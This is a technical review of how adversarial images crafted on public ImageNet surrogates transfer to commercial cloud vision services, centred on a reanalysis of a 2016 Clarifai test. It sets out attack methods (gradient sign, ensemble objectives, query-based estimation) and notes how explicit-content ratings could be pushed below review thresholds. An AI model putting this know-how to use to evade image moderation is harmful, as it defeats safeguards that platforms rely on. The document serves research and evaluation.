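# Transfer of adversarial images to commercial cloud vision services with unknown label sets

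## What cloud vision services return and what an attacker cannot see

A cloud vision service is a commercial system that accepts an uploaded image and returns a list of labels, boxes around objects, a rating for sexual or violent content, or the text in the picture. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and the smaller company Clarifai have sold such services. Customers use them to index photo collections and to screen what their users upload, and Google Cloud (2015) advertised both uses when it announced its Vision API. Since 2016 researchers have tested whether slight, deliberate changes to an image can make these services return wrong results, even when the researchers know nothing about the underlying models.

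### Classifiers, adversarial images and transfer

An image classifier computes a score for each label in a fixed list from an image's pixel values, and its answer is the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the labels that people have given to a large collection of images. The usual collection in this field is ImageNet, whose 2012 competition version has 1,000 labels. Many are narrow, such as "viaduct", "dogsled" and "Old English sheepdog". A classifier trained on this version has these 1,000 labels as its label set, and it has to pick one of them even when the picture shows something else.

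Good ImageNet classifiers are free to download, parameters included. Anyone who holds the parameters can compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the classifier's error grows when that value rises a little. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes the error grow:

x* = x + ε · sign(gradient)

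An altered version x* of an image x is adversarial if the classifier misclassifies it but a person still sees the original content.

An attacker cannot compute a gradient for a model that sits on Google's servers. They can compute one on a model of their own, called the surrogate, use it to make an adversarial image, and send that image to Google in the hope that it works there too. An adversarial image is said to transfer when it misleads a model that was not used to make it. Transfer is common, and Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found it even between very different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. Part of the explanation seems to be that models trained for the same task have similar borders between their labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box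 Attacks*, plotted those borders around a photograph of an anemone fish for five ImageNet classifiers and found that they lined up closely. A change that moves the photograph out of the "anemone fish" region on one model therefore tends to move it out on the others.

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the service gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, as Liu and colleagues did when they chose "window screen" for a photograph of a viaduct. Non-targeted attacks are measured by the misclassification rate, which is the share of adversarial images for which the service no longer returns an acceptable label for the original content. Targeted attacks are measured by the matching rate, which is the share for which the service returns a label that people judge equivalent to the target. The matching rate is nearly always much lower than the misclassification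 rate.

### How large the change is

An altered image is only interesting if a person still recognises it, so papers report how far they moved the pixels. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget caps the largest change to any one of these numbers. Under a budget of 16 no value may move by more than 16 in either direction (an L-infinity limit, in the mathematical term). The root mean square deviation, or RMSD, describes the typical change instead:

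RMSD = √( Σ (x*ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N )

where i runs over all N values in the image.

Suppose an attack changes the four values of a small image by +16, −16, +8 and 0. The largest change is 16, so the image just meets a budget of 16. The squared changes are 256, 256, 64 and 0, and their mean is 144, so the RMSD is 12. If the attack had changed all four values by 16, the RMSD would also have been 16. The RMSD can never exceed the largest change, which helps when comparing papers that use different measures. For example, the images that Liu and colleagues made on a single surrogate have an average RMSD of about 23. An image with that RMSD must contain at least one value that changed by 23 or more, so it exceeds a budget of 16.

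Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 255. A limit of 0.05 on the smaller scale is about 13 on the usual one, and 0.3 is about 77.

### What the services return

A labelling service returns several labels at once. Google Cloud gives each label an identifier, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a separate "topicality" value for its relevance to the picture as a whole. Clarifai's labels are a looser mix of objects, scenery, numbers and moods. For their unaltered image of a viaduct, Liu and colleagues listed five of the labels Clarifai returned, which were "bridge", "sight", "arch", "river" and "sky". For a dogsled, they listed "group together", "four", "sledge", "sled" and "enjoyment". They printed the rarest labels first, so these are not necessarily the ones in which Clarifai's model had most confidence. The answers are sensible, but "viaduct" is not among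 the five listed for that image, so a naive comparison with ImageNet's label would score a correct answer as an error.

An object detector also reports where things are. In the example in Google Cloud's *Detect multiple objects*, a photograph of a bicycle against a wall yields six findings, each with a name, an identifier, a score and the corners of a rectangle. They include a bicycle wheel at 0.90, the bicycle at 0.89, a picture frame at 0.62 and a door at 0.52. The wheel's rectangle appears a second time as "tire", with a score of 0.56. An attack on a detector can thus succeed in more ways than an attack on a classifier, by removing a box, moving it, or changing only its label.

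Explicit-content raters have a narrower task. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) and gives a sample response in which violence is "LIKELY" and racy content "POSSIBLE". The full scale has five steps, from "VERY_UNLIKELY" to "VERY_LIKELY". Google Cloud (2016) explained that the neural network computes a score from 0 to 1 for each category, but the customer receives only the word. An attack can therefore change the hidden score a lot without changing the word, or change the word with a tiny shift if the score was already near a threshold. The same post suggested that customers check by hand only images rated "POSSIBLE" or higher. For a customer who follows that advice, the only change that matters is a drop from "POSSIBLE" or above to "UNLIKELY" or below. Clarifai's rater, by contrast, returned a numerical probability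 that an image was not safe for work.

Text readers return strings, so they have no fixed label set. According to Google Cloud's *Detect and extract text from images*, the response contains the entire extracted text, the individual words, and a bounding box for each word. An ImageNet surrogate is trained to classify objects, which has no obvious bearing on whether a service reads a street sign correctly.

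### What stays hidden

The provider does not disclose the model's architecture, meaning the type, number and arrangement of its layers. The service may also not rely on a single model. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) attacked services that detect violence, pornography and politicians on five platforms. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, they warn that such services can combine object detection, image segmentation and, in complicated cases, human judgment.

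The attacker also cannot see the training data or how the service preprocesses an upload before a model receives it. The service may shrink, crop or recompress the image, and each of these steps alters pixel values that the attacker set carefully. An attacker with a surrogate model knows its input size, but can only guess at the service's preprocessing.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, noted that attackers did not know the list of possible labels for Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition or Clarifai. They put Google's list at several thousand labels. The lists may differ even within one company. Microsoft Azure's *Object detection* states that there is "no formal relationship" between the vocabulary of its tagging feature and that of its object detector. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore picks a target label from ImageNet's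 1,000 without knowing whether the service can return it.

An attacker can see the scores but cannot tell exactly what they mean. Google Cloud's entry for a returned label in *google.cloud.vision v1.types.EntityAnnotation* describes the number only as the "overall score of the result". The scores are not shares of one total, since *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) shows a Google response with nine labels whose scores add up to 634%. Li and colleagues also found no correlation between the scores for different classes, and mention that Alibaba's ran from 0 to 100. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how much a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for "bridge" means.

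### Three situations under one name

Researchers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. In the literature on cloud services, the term covers at least three situations, and success rates in one are a poor guide to success rates in the others.

When the attacker supplies the training data, the provider hides only the model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used MetaMind, a company that automatically trained models on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey handwritten digits, and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose design they did not know. They then simulated an outsider with very little data. They used MetaMind's model to label 150 other digits and trained a surrogate on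 the results. For each image, they next computed the direction in which the surrogate's output changed fastest, took a small step that way, and had MetaMind's model label the new image too. Each round doubled the collection. After six rounds the surrogate classified only 81.20% of digits correctly, but its decision boundaries roughly matched those of MetaMind's model, which misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images made with the surrogate.

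The same procedure worked on models that Amazon and Google had trained on uploaded MNIST data. With 800 queries and a simple surrogate (logistic regression), Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial images and Google's misclassified 88.94%. A refined version with 2,000 queries raised Google's rate to 97.72%.

These rates are high, but the conditions favored the attackers, who knew all ten possible labels. The limit on the change was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times a budget of 16 out of 255, and a black-and-white digit stays recognizable under such a change better than a photograph would. To address the objection that their starting digits resembled the training data too closely, Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, started again from those, and still reached 78.72% on MetaMind. But as Liu and colleagues pointed out, the experimenters still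 controlled both the training set and the test set. The Google service that Papernot and colleagues attacked was the Google Cloud Prediction API, which customers trained on their own data. Google Cloud Vision is a different product, which Google trained on its own images and sells ready to use.

Google Cloud Vision was the object of the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues, and it belongs to the second situation: the provider trained the model, and the attacker sends it a great many queries. Theirs is a query-based attack, which needs no surrogate because it estimates the gradient from the service's own answers. The attacker makes about fifty noisy copies of the current image, reads off the target label's score for each, and averages the noise patterns with those scores as weights:

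gradient ≈ (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

F is the score, δᵢ is the i-th noise pattern, σ is the strength of the noise, and n is the number of copies. The estimate points more toward patterns that raised the score. The attacker moves the image a step in the estimated direction and repeats the process.

Google's short lists of labels pose a problem for this method. A photograph of skiers gets no score for "dog", so the attacker has no score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues instead started with a photograph of a dog and changed it step by step to look more like the skiers, keeping "dog" on the list throughout. The final image looked like the skiers, with every pixel value within 0.1 of the skiing photograph (about 26 on the 0-to-255 scale), and Google's top label for it was "dog" at 91%. "Snow" and "winter" were still on the list, but the skiing labels were gone. In their 2017 paper, they had also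 run a non-targeted attack on a photograph of a rifle by lowering the highest score of any label close in meaning to "gun".

Those single demonstrations don't give success rates. Ilyas and colleagues measured rates on an ImageNet classifier they ran themselves, limiting which outputs the attack could use. With scores for all labels, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label and no score, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries. At the price Li and colleagues listed for Google in 2019, $1.50 per thousand queries, the median attack on one image would cost about $74 with the top label and score, and about $4,000 with the label alone. Papernot and colleagues add that providers can easily notice large numbers of queries,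 although an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

In the third situation, the provider trained the model and the attacker gets no feedback while making the images. The attacker computes each image entirely on public surrogate models, uploads it once, and uses the service's answer only to score the attack. Liu and colleagues worked this way when they sent ImageNet-based adversarial images to Clarifai in 2016.

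This report focuses on the third situation because it is the only one of the three that isolates transfer. A query-based attack can succeed on a service that has nothing in common with any public classifier, since all the information it needs comes from the service itself. If an image finished in advance changes the service's answer, either the hidden model shares some weakness with the surrogates or it is so fragile that almost any disturbance would change its answer. A comparison with ordinary noise can help distinguish the two. This situation also requires the least from an attacker, who uploads each image once, for a fraction of a cent, without a suspicious run of near-identical pictures. The mismatch between label sets causes the most difficulty here, because the attacker targets labels from one list and has to judge the result using labels from another.

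Ilyas and colleagues thought transfer was the weaker method. They compared Liu and colleagues' 18% success rate for targeted images on Clarifai with their own rates of 94% and 99%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with a known list of 1,000 labels, where a match is a matter of fact. Clarifai's list was unknown, so Liu and colleagues had to decide which labels were close enough to the target.

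## How an image is crafted against several classifiers and sent to a service

Before Liu and colleagues sent any images to Clarifai, they tried their attacks on five public ImageNet classifiers, where they knew every label and could count matches exactly. Three were ResNets, which share a design and differ mainly in their number of layers (50, 101 and 152). The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, each have their own design. Liu and colleagues picked 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and for each one they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true label.

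### Attacking a single surrogate

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step. Liu and colleagues mostly used a slower method, which takes 100 smaller steps and computes a new gradient for each. They computed the steps with Adam, an algorithm normally used to train neural networks. Its main setting, the learning rate, controls the size of each step.

With a learning rate of 0.125, the images misled their own surrogate every time, at an average RMSD of only 1.2 to 1.6. They hardly transferred, since the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. With a learning rate of 4, the RMSD rose to about 23 and most of the images transferred. Depending on the pair of networks, the second network now classified between 5% and 39% of them correctly. (The paper's text puts the minimum at 12%, but its table has 5% for images made on VGG-16 and tested on GoogLeNet.)

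Target labels were much harder to transfer. Each surrogate assigned the target label to all 100 images crafted against it, but the other networks assigned it to at most 4% of them. Changing the images more barely helped. When Liu and colleagues raised the RMSD to about 31, the best rate on another network was still only 5%.

### The ensemble objective

Liu and colleagues guessed that an image which misleads several models at once is more likely to mislead one more. They therefore computed each image on an ensemble of four surrogates and kept the fifth network aside as a stand-in for the hidden model. For k surrogates, the attack looks for the image x* that minimises

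−log( Σ αᵢ Jᵢ(x*) ) + λ · d(x, x*)

Here Jᵢ(x*) is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target label, and the αᵢ are weights that add up to 1. The last term is the distance between the altered image and the original, multiplied by a constant λ. Liu and colleagues gave all four surrogates the same weight. They set λ to 0, so the objective did not penalize large changes, and only the learning rate and the number of steps kept the image near the original. In each of the 100 steps, they computed a separate Adam update for each surrogate, with a learning rate of 8, then added the four updates and applied the sum to the image.

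The objective averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so an image that misleads only one surrogate can still have the lowest loss. Suppose there are two surrogates with equal weights, and one candidate image gets a target probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.001 on the second. The average is 0.4505, which gives a loss of 0.80. Another candidate gets 0.3 on both, which gives a loss of 1.20. The attack minimises the loss, so it selects the first candidate. If the attacker instead takes the logarithm for each surrogate and then averages, the first candidate's loss is 3.51 and the second's is still 1.20, so the attack selects the second.

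The gradients show the same problem. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For the lopsided candidate, raising the target logit by a small amount lowers the loss by about 0.1 times that amount on the first surrogate, but only about 0.001 times on the second. The gradient is therefore larger for the surrogate that already gives the target label. With averaged log losses, the factors are 0.05 for the first surrogate and 0.5 for the second, so the gradient is larger for the one that does not yet give the target label. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) traces the weak gradient to a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the surrogate's own probability for the label. This factor is never more than a quarter and almost vanishes when p is near 0.

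The separate Adam updates probably reduce the problem. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a surrogate with a tiny gradient can still move the image about as far as the others.

Averaging the surrogates' logits can, however, work better than averaging their log losses. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared three ways of combining surrogates in a non-targeted attack with a budget of 16. They attacked three networks at a time and tested the images on a fourth, using 1,000 photographs. In their strongest attack, averaging logits misled the held-out network on 70% to 88% of images, averaging probabilities on 67% to 83%, and averaging losses on 65% to 82%. Averaging logits had the highest success rate in every comparison, and averaging probabilities did slightly better than averaging losses.

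The worked example may explain that last result, because its outcome reverses when the attack is non-targeted. Suppose the same numbers are the probabilities of the true label, which the attacker now wants to lower by maximising the loss. Averaging the probabilities gives a higher loss for the image with 0.3 on both surrogates (1.20 against 0.80). Averaging the log losses gives a higher loss for the image with 0.9 and 0.001 (3.51 against 1.20), although the first surrogate still classifies it correctly.

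### Results on the held-out network

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for the network they left out of the ensemble. "First" means the label had the highest probability, and "top five" means it was among the five highest.

| Held-out network | Targeted: target label first | Targeted: target label in top five | Non-targeted: true label first | Non-targeted: true label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
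| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% | 2% | 11% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% | 6% | 20% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% | 5% | 15% |

The matching rate on the held-out network was 11% to 46%, against at most 5% for single surrogates at a similar RMSD of about 30. The ensemble must account for most of that gain. The non-targeted images had smaller changes, with an RMSD of about 17, and the held-out network still classified at most 6% of them correctly. With 100 photographs, each percentage point is one image, so a gap of two or three points in the table means little.

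The surrogates themselves did not always give the target label, with matching rates from 63% to 99%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which does not require any individual surrogate to give the target label.

The three ResNets have the highest matching rates in the table, but the ensemble used against each one included two closely related models. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relation in their ensembles, so their rates of 24% and 11% are probably better estimates for a service whose architecture the attacker does not know. The top-five columns also matter because services usually return several labels. A non-targeted attack can push the true label out of first place but leave it on the list, as happened for roughly one image in ten.

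All five networks are convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) retested the equal-weight ensemble with four convolutional surrogates and a budget of 16. The surrogates misclassified more than 99% of the non-targeted images, but four transformers misclassified only 32% to 68% of them. Each of the four transformers gave the target label for less than 1% of the targeted images.

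The smaller budget explains part of the difference from 2016, when the targeted images had an RMSD of about 30. Architecture also matters. In another comparison by Wang and colleagues, a standard attack using only ResNet-50 under the same budget misled three other convolutional networks on 37% to 58% of images, but the four transformers on only 15% to 28%.

Attackers can do better than a plain average of a few convolutional networks. The strongest ensemble method in the non-targeted benchmark of Wang and colleagues samples many slightly different versions of a surrogate after one round of extra training. In the targeted test, the four transformers gave the target label to 15% to 69% of the images made with this method. An attacker can also include transformers among the surrogates. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) increased the number of surrogates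 of both kinds from four to six and then eight, and the average success rate across 17 test networks rose for every attack it compared.

### Why some images transfer and others do not

Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients of different networks for the same photograph. A network's gradient is the direction of change in the image that raises its error fastest. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average cosine between any two of the five networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, so their gradients were almost perpendicular. They were still slightly more aligned than two random directions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size.

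This makes transfer look surprising, but the networks' aligned borders around the anemone fish photograph help to explain it. Liu and colleagues plotted a plane through the space of images, centred on that photograph. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. On all five networks, the region of correct answers was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A network can therefore have a nearby border along VGG-16's gradient even when its own gradient points elsewhere.

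The networks also tend to make the same mistakes. In that slice, the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Across all the non-targeted images that Liu and colleagues made on VGG-16 with Adam, when two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although 999 wrong labels were possible.

The region that VGG-16 classified correctly had a small hole close to the photograph. A very small change can move the image into this hole, where VGG-16 misclassifies it, but the other networks have no hole there and still classify it correctly. This may be why the images with an RMSD below 2 transferred so badly.

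For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues plotted another slice, this time towards an image they had made using every network except ResNet-101. The regions where the four surrogates gave the target label nearly coincided. ResNet-101's region had almost the same centre but a much smaller area. If this is typical, a targeted image transfers when it lands near the common centre and fails when it lands closer to the edge. Both slices pass through the same photograph, though, so they offer only limited support for the explanation.

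The slices may also explain why one-step attacks rarely produced the target label. A one-step attack computes the gradient once and moves the image along a straight line. In the first slice, each of the five networks gave only between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels. A straight line within that slice can reach only those labels, which are unlikely to include a target chosen in advance. In the one-step targeted attacks on the ensemble, no network, including the surrogates, gave the target label for more than 1% of the images. An attack with 100 steps computes a new gradient at each step, so its path can bend towards the target.

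One-step attacks were also weaker when any wrong label counted as success. At an RMSD of about 17, the held-out network still classified 19% to 26% of the one-step ensemble images correctly, compared with 0% to 6% of the Adam images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's gradient is almost perpendicular to each member's gradient. That seems too strong, because the average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length is at 60 degrees to each of them, and the angle approaches 90 degrees only for a surrogate whose gradient is much smaller than the rest. Still, a step at 60 degrees moves the image only half as far in each surrogate's own best direction, so the image needs a larger change to cross all the borders.

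### From the surrogates to the service

A service receives an image file, whereas a test network in the laboratory can receive the exact numbers that the attack computed. The attacker first crops or shrinks the photograph to the size the surrogates accept, usually 224 by 224 pixels, then computes the alteration, rounds the values to whole numbers between 0 and 255, and saves the result. Rounding shifts each value by at most half a unit, which is small compared with a budget of 16, but Wang and colleagues note that several studies skip this step and test images with fractional values, and recommend saving every image as a PNG or JPG file before measuring transfer.

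The service then has to resize the image to fit its own model. Networks take fixed input sizes, and *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-19 and 299 by 299 for Inception v3. If the hidden model takes 299-pixel images, the service has to enlarge a 224-pixel upload, and most scaling methods compute each new pixel by blending neighbouring ones. This blending would greatly weaken an alteration that flips direction from one pixel to the next. The attacker would also have to guess the scaling algorithm, since the major machine-learning frameworks include several (*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, 2023).

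The attacker controls only the file format in which an image travels to the service. Li and colleagues sent their images directly to the services as PNG files of 224 by 224 pixels. They found that JPEG hindered adversarial images "to a certain extent" while PNG did not, because PNG compression preserves every pixel value. They mention this in passing, without figures, and the finding concerns their own attacks, which edit pixels without using a surrogate's gradient. PNG also preserves the pixel values only until the image arrives, since the service may then recompress it.

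Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked the ImageNet classifier OverFeat with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the images as JPEGs at quality 75 out of 100. OverFeat classified 58% of the unaltered images correctly. Changes of 1 per pixel value cut this to 23%, and compression brought it back up to 48%. Compression helped less against larger changes, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% for changes of 5 and from 9% to 17% for changes of 10.

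Disturbing the pixels at random does not produce the same recovery. When Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled the positions of the changes JPEG makes to an image and added them to the adversarial images with changes of size 1, accuracy fell to 7%. They tested each image on the network it was made for. A transferred image probably fools its target by a smaller margin, so compression may undo more of its effect.

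*MissClick* (2026) reports much larger losses for attacks on a different kind of model, one that finds the right place to click in a screenshot. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur cut non-targeted success from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. Targeted success dropped below 5% on both. Target labels may be more fragile here for the same reason that they transfer badly, since a small shift is enough to move an image out of a small region. The attack tested was not designed to withstand compression or blur, and *MissClick* warns that the results do not cover an attacker who plans for them.

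The number of iterations may also matter. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, re-ran the ensemble method with AlexNet, VGG-19 and three ResNets as surrogates. More iterations gave cleaner images, with the RMSD (converted from Goodman's peak signal-to-noise ratios) falling from about 12 after 10 iterations to about 1.9 after 200. Goodman infers that the cleaner images overfit the surrogates, meaning that they rely on quirks of those particular networks, and that they transfer less well once a service has preprocessed them.

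Goodman gives no transfer rates for the different numbers of iterations. The inference also has a competing explanation, because the images with more iterations had much smaller changes, and small changes transfer badly anyway, as the 2016 results for images with an RMSD below 2 showed. Dong and colleagues separated the effect of iterations from that of size by keeping the budget at 16 while varying the number of steps from 1 to 10. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, transfer gradually declined as a plain iterative attack took more steps, which supports the overfitting explanation. With momentum, a technique in which each step also uses the gradients of all earlier steps, the success rate stayed high.

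The decline did not occur with ensembles. When Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three surrogates, ten plain steps transferred better than one to every held-out network they tried. On Inception v3, for example, the attack succeeded for 72% of images with ten steps and 46% with one. Optimizing an image to mislead three networks leaves less room to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

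## The 2016 test on Clarifai

After the tests on public networks, Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai, knowing almost nothing about its model. They first uploaded the 100 original photographs and judged Clarifai's labels correct for all of them. They then uploaded 400 adversarial versions, 200 targeted and 200 non-targeted. They had generated half of each kind using VGG-16 alone and the other half using an ensemble of ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with the objective that averages the four models' probabilities.

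All 400 images came from the earlier experiments. Their average RMSD is therefore on record, and so are their results on the public networks.

| Images | Surrogates | Average RMSD | Labels irrelevant to the original content | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | VGG-16 | 22.5 | "most" | does not apply |
| Non-targeted | Ensemble | 17.2 | "most" | does not apply |
| Targeted | VGG-16 | 23.6 | 57% | 2% |
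| Targeted | Ensemble | 30.7 | 76% | 18% |

For the non-targeted images, the paper gives no exact transfer rate and says only that "most of them can transfer". On the public networks, the ensemble's non-targeted images transferred better than VGG-16's even though they had smaller changes, but the paper doesn't show whether this was also true on Clarifai.

An image could count in both of the last two columns if its labels no longer matched the original content and matched the target's instead. Of the 76 ensemble images whose labels no longer matched the original, at most 18 matched the target, so at least 58 received labels that matched neither. Targeted attacks on Clarifai therefore usually produced a wrong answer that the attacker had not chosen.

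### What Clarifai returned

Liu and colleagues printed Clarifai's labels for some of the targeted images, five per image. Here are six of them.

| Photograph | Target label | Clarifai's labels for the original | Clarifai's labels for the adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viaduct | window screen | bridge, sight, arch, river, sky | window, wall, old, decoration, design |
| Rose hip | stupa | fruit, fall, food, little, wildlife | Buddha, gold, temple, celebration, artistic |
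| Junco (a small bird) | eel | frost, sparrow, pigeon, ice, frosty | swimming, underwater, fish, water, one |
| Holster | ground beetle | pistol, force, bullet, protection, cartridge | shell, shell (food), antenna, insect, invertebrate |
| French bulldog | kite | bulldog, studio, boxer, eye, bull | visuals, feather, wing, pet, print |
| Mongoose | maillot (a swimsuit) | fox, rodent, predator, fur, park | motley, shape, horizontal, abstract, bright |

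The rose hip is the most striking case. Clarifai returned "Buddha" and "temple", which fit a stupa, a Buddhist shrine, but have nothing to do with a photograph of a red fruit. The junco is nearly as striking, since the labels changed from describing a bird in the snow to describing a fish under water. Neither "stupa" nor "eel" appears among the printed labels, and Clarifai may not have had a label for either, but it returned words related to both.

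The viaduct result is less clear. "Window" matches the target well, but "wall" and "old" would also suit many stone viaducts. Judging the bulldog result requires knowing that its target, ImageNet's "kite", is the bird of prey and not the toy. "Feather" and "wing" are therefore good matches, although "pet" still fits the bulldog. The mongoose image lost its original labels but gained none related to its target, a swimsuit.

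Liu and colleagues listed the rarest labels first and used Clarifai's confidence only to break ties. They had good reason to rank common labels lower, because Clarifai attached words like "nature" and "people" to all sorts of pictures, and a list of such words would tell a reader little. But this order favours vivid, specific labels, which affects how convincing these examples look.

It can also hide correct answers. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so "dog" was probably a common label in Clarifai's results. For the unaltered photograph of a curly-coated retriever, the printed labels are "eye", "looking", "pet", "canine" and "dog", in that order. Suppose Clarifai had also returned "dog" for the altered bulldog, with a confidence of 0.95, along with five rarer labels at 0.80. The printed list would contain only the five rarer labels, and a reader would conclude that Clarifai no longer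 recognized a dog, even though "dog" had the highest confidence. The paper prints no confidence scores, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

### The judges' standard

All four percentages depend on what the paper calls a "subjective measure". Liu and colleagues decided for themselves whether a list of labels was relevant to the photograph and whether it was close to the target, and they give no rule for either decision. They also do not report how many people judged the lists, whether those people knew the target label, whether they saw all of Clarifai's labels or only the five rarest, or how often judges agreed.

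Liu and colleagues must have used a lenient standard for the original photographs, because they accepted Clarifai's labels for all 100. The printed labels for a broom were "dust", "brick", "rustic", "stone" and "dirty", none of which names a broom. For the mongoose, Clarifai returned the names of two other kinds of animal, together with "predator" and "fur". A lenient standard is reasonable for a service with its own vocabulary, provided that it also applies to the altered images.

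Judged as leniently as the originals, some of the altered images would still count as correctly labelled. Examples are the bulldog labelled "pet" and a zebra with "apiary" as its target label, for which Clarifai returned "wood", "people", "outdoors" and "nature". "Outdoors" and "nature" describe a zebra on the savanna about as well as "scenic" and "landscape" describe a yurt, and Clarifai's labels for the unaltered yurt were accepted as correct. Liu and colleagues did not mark which examples went into the 57% and the 76%, so they may have counted the zebra and the bulldog as still correct. If they judged altered images more strictly than originals, both figures are too high.

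The matching rate depends on the judge as well. The paper's appendix prints eleven further examples, including the last four in the table above. In five of them, the new labels clearly fit the target:

- The eel, the ground beetle and the kite drew the labels in the table.
- A jacamar, which is a tropical bird, drew "feather" and "bird".
- A fly drew "insect".

Three more matches are debatable. For prairie chicken, Clarifai returned "wildlife" and "animal" but not "bird". For hamster, it returned "animal" but also "bird", and for comic book, "graffiti" and "painting". For the remaining three (maillot, rugby ball and apiary), it returned few or no labels that fit. A strict judge would count five matches, and a generous one would count eight. Liu and colleagues chose which examples to print, so these counts don't measure the overall match rate, but they show how much that rate could depend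 on the judge.

An outsider can repeat only part of the work. Liu and colleagues published the list of photographs and target labels, along with code that supported only GoogLeNet as a surrogate, and promised to add ensembles later. With some effort, other researchers could use this material to make similar images. But they could not re-evaluate the 2016 results without Clarifai's full output, and uploading new images would test whatever model Clarifai runs now.

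### How much 100 photographs can tell

Even with perfect judges, a rate measured on 100 photographs is uncertain, because another 100 would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed one reasonably well. The simplest formula would put the lower end for 2% below zero, so the Wilson interval is a better choice here:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

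Here p is the observed rate, n is 100 and z is 1.96. The results are:

| Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2% close to the target (VGG-16) | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 18% close to the target (ensemble) | 11.7% to 26.7% |
| 57% irrelevant (VGG-16) | 47.2% to 66.3% |
| 76% irrelevant (ensemble) | 66.8% to 83.3% |

The intervals for 2% and 18% are far apart, but the ratio between the two rates is much less certain. It is nine in these 100 photographs, though the underlying ratio could easily be four or twenty.

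Both attacks used the same photographs and target labels, so they can be compared more precisely. This comparison depends only on the photographs where one attack succeeded and the other failed. Liu and colleagues did not publish results for each photograph, but the totals allow only a few possible splits. In the split least favourable to the ensemble, the ensemble alone succeeded on 18 photographs and VGG-16 alone on two. If the two attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000.

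The judges' leniency weakens this conclusion only slightly. If a stricter judge had rejected six of the ensemble's 18 matches and neither of VGG-16's two, a split at least as uneven as the resulting 12 to 2 would still occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

The gap between 57% and 76% is less certain. In the least favourable case, only the ensemble's images misled Clarifai on 43 photographs and only VGG-16's did on 24. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the judges had ruled differently on a few images, the gap could have been indistinguishable from chance.

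These calculations also treat the 100 photographs as a random sample, but Liu and colleagues used only photographs that all five public networks classified correctly. Such photographs are probably clearer than most of what customers upload to Clarifai.

### The ensemble images were also more distorted

The ensemble's targeted images come from four surrogates instead of VGG-16 alone, and their average RMSD is 30.7 instead of 23.6. RMSD is calculated from squared changes, and by that measure the ensemble images contain 1.7 times as much change. Either difference could have raised the rates on Clarifai.

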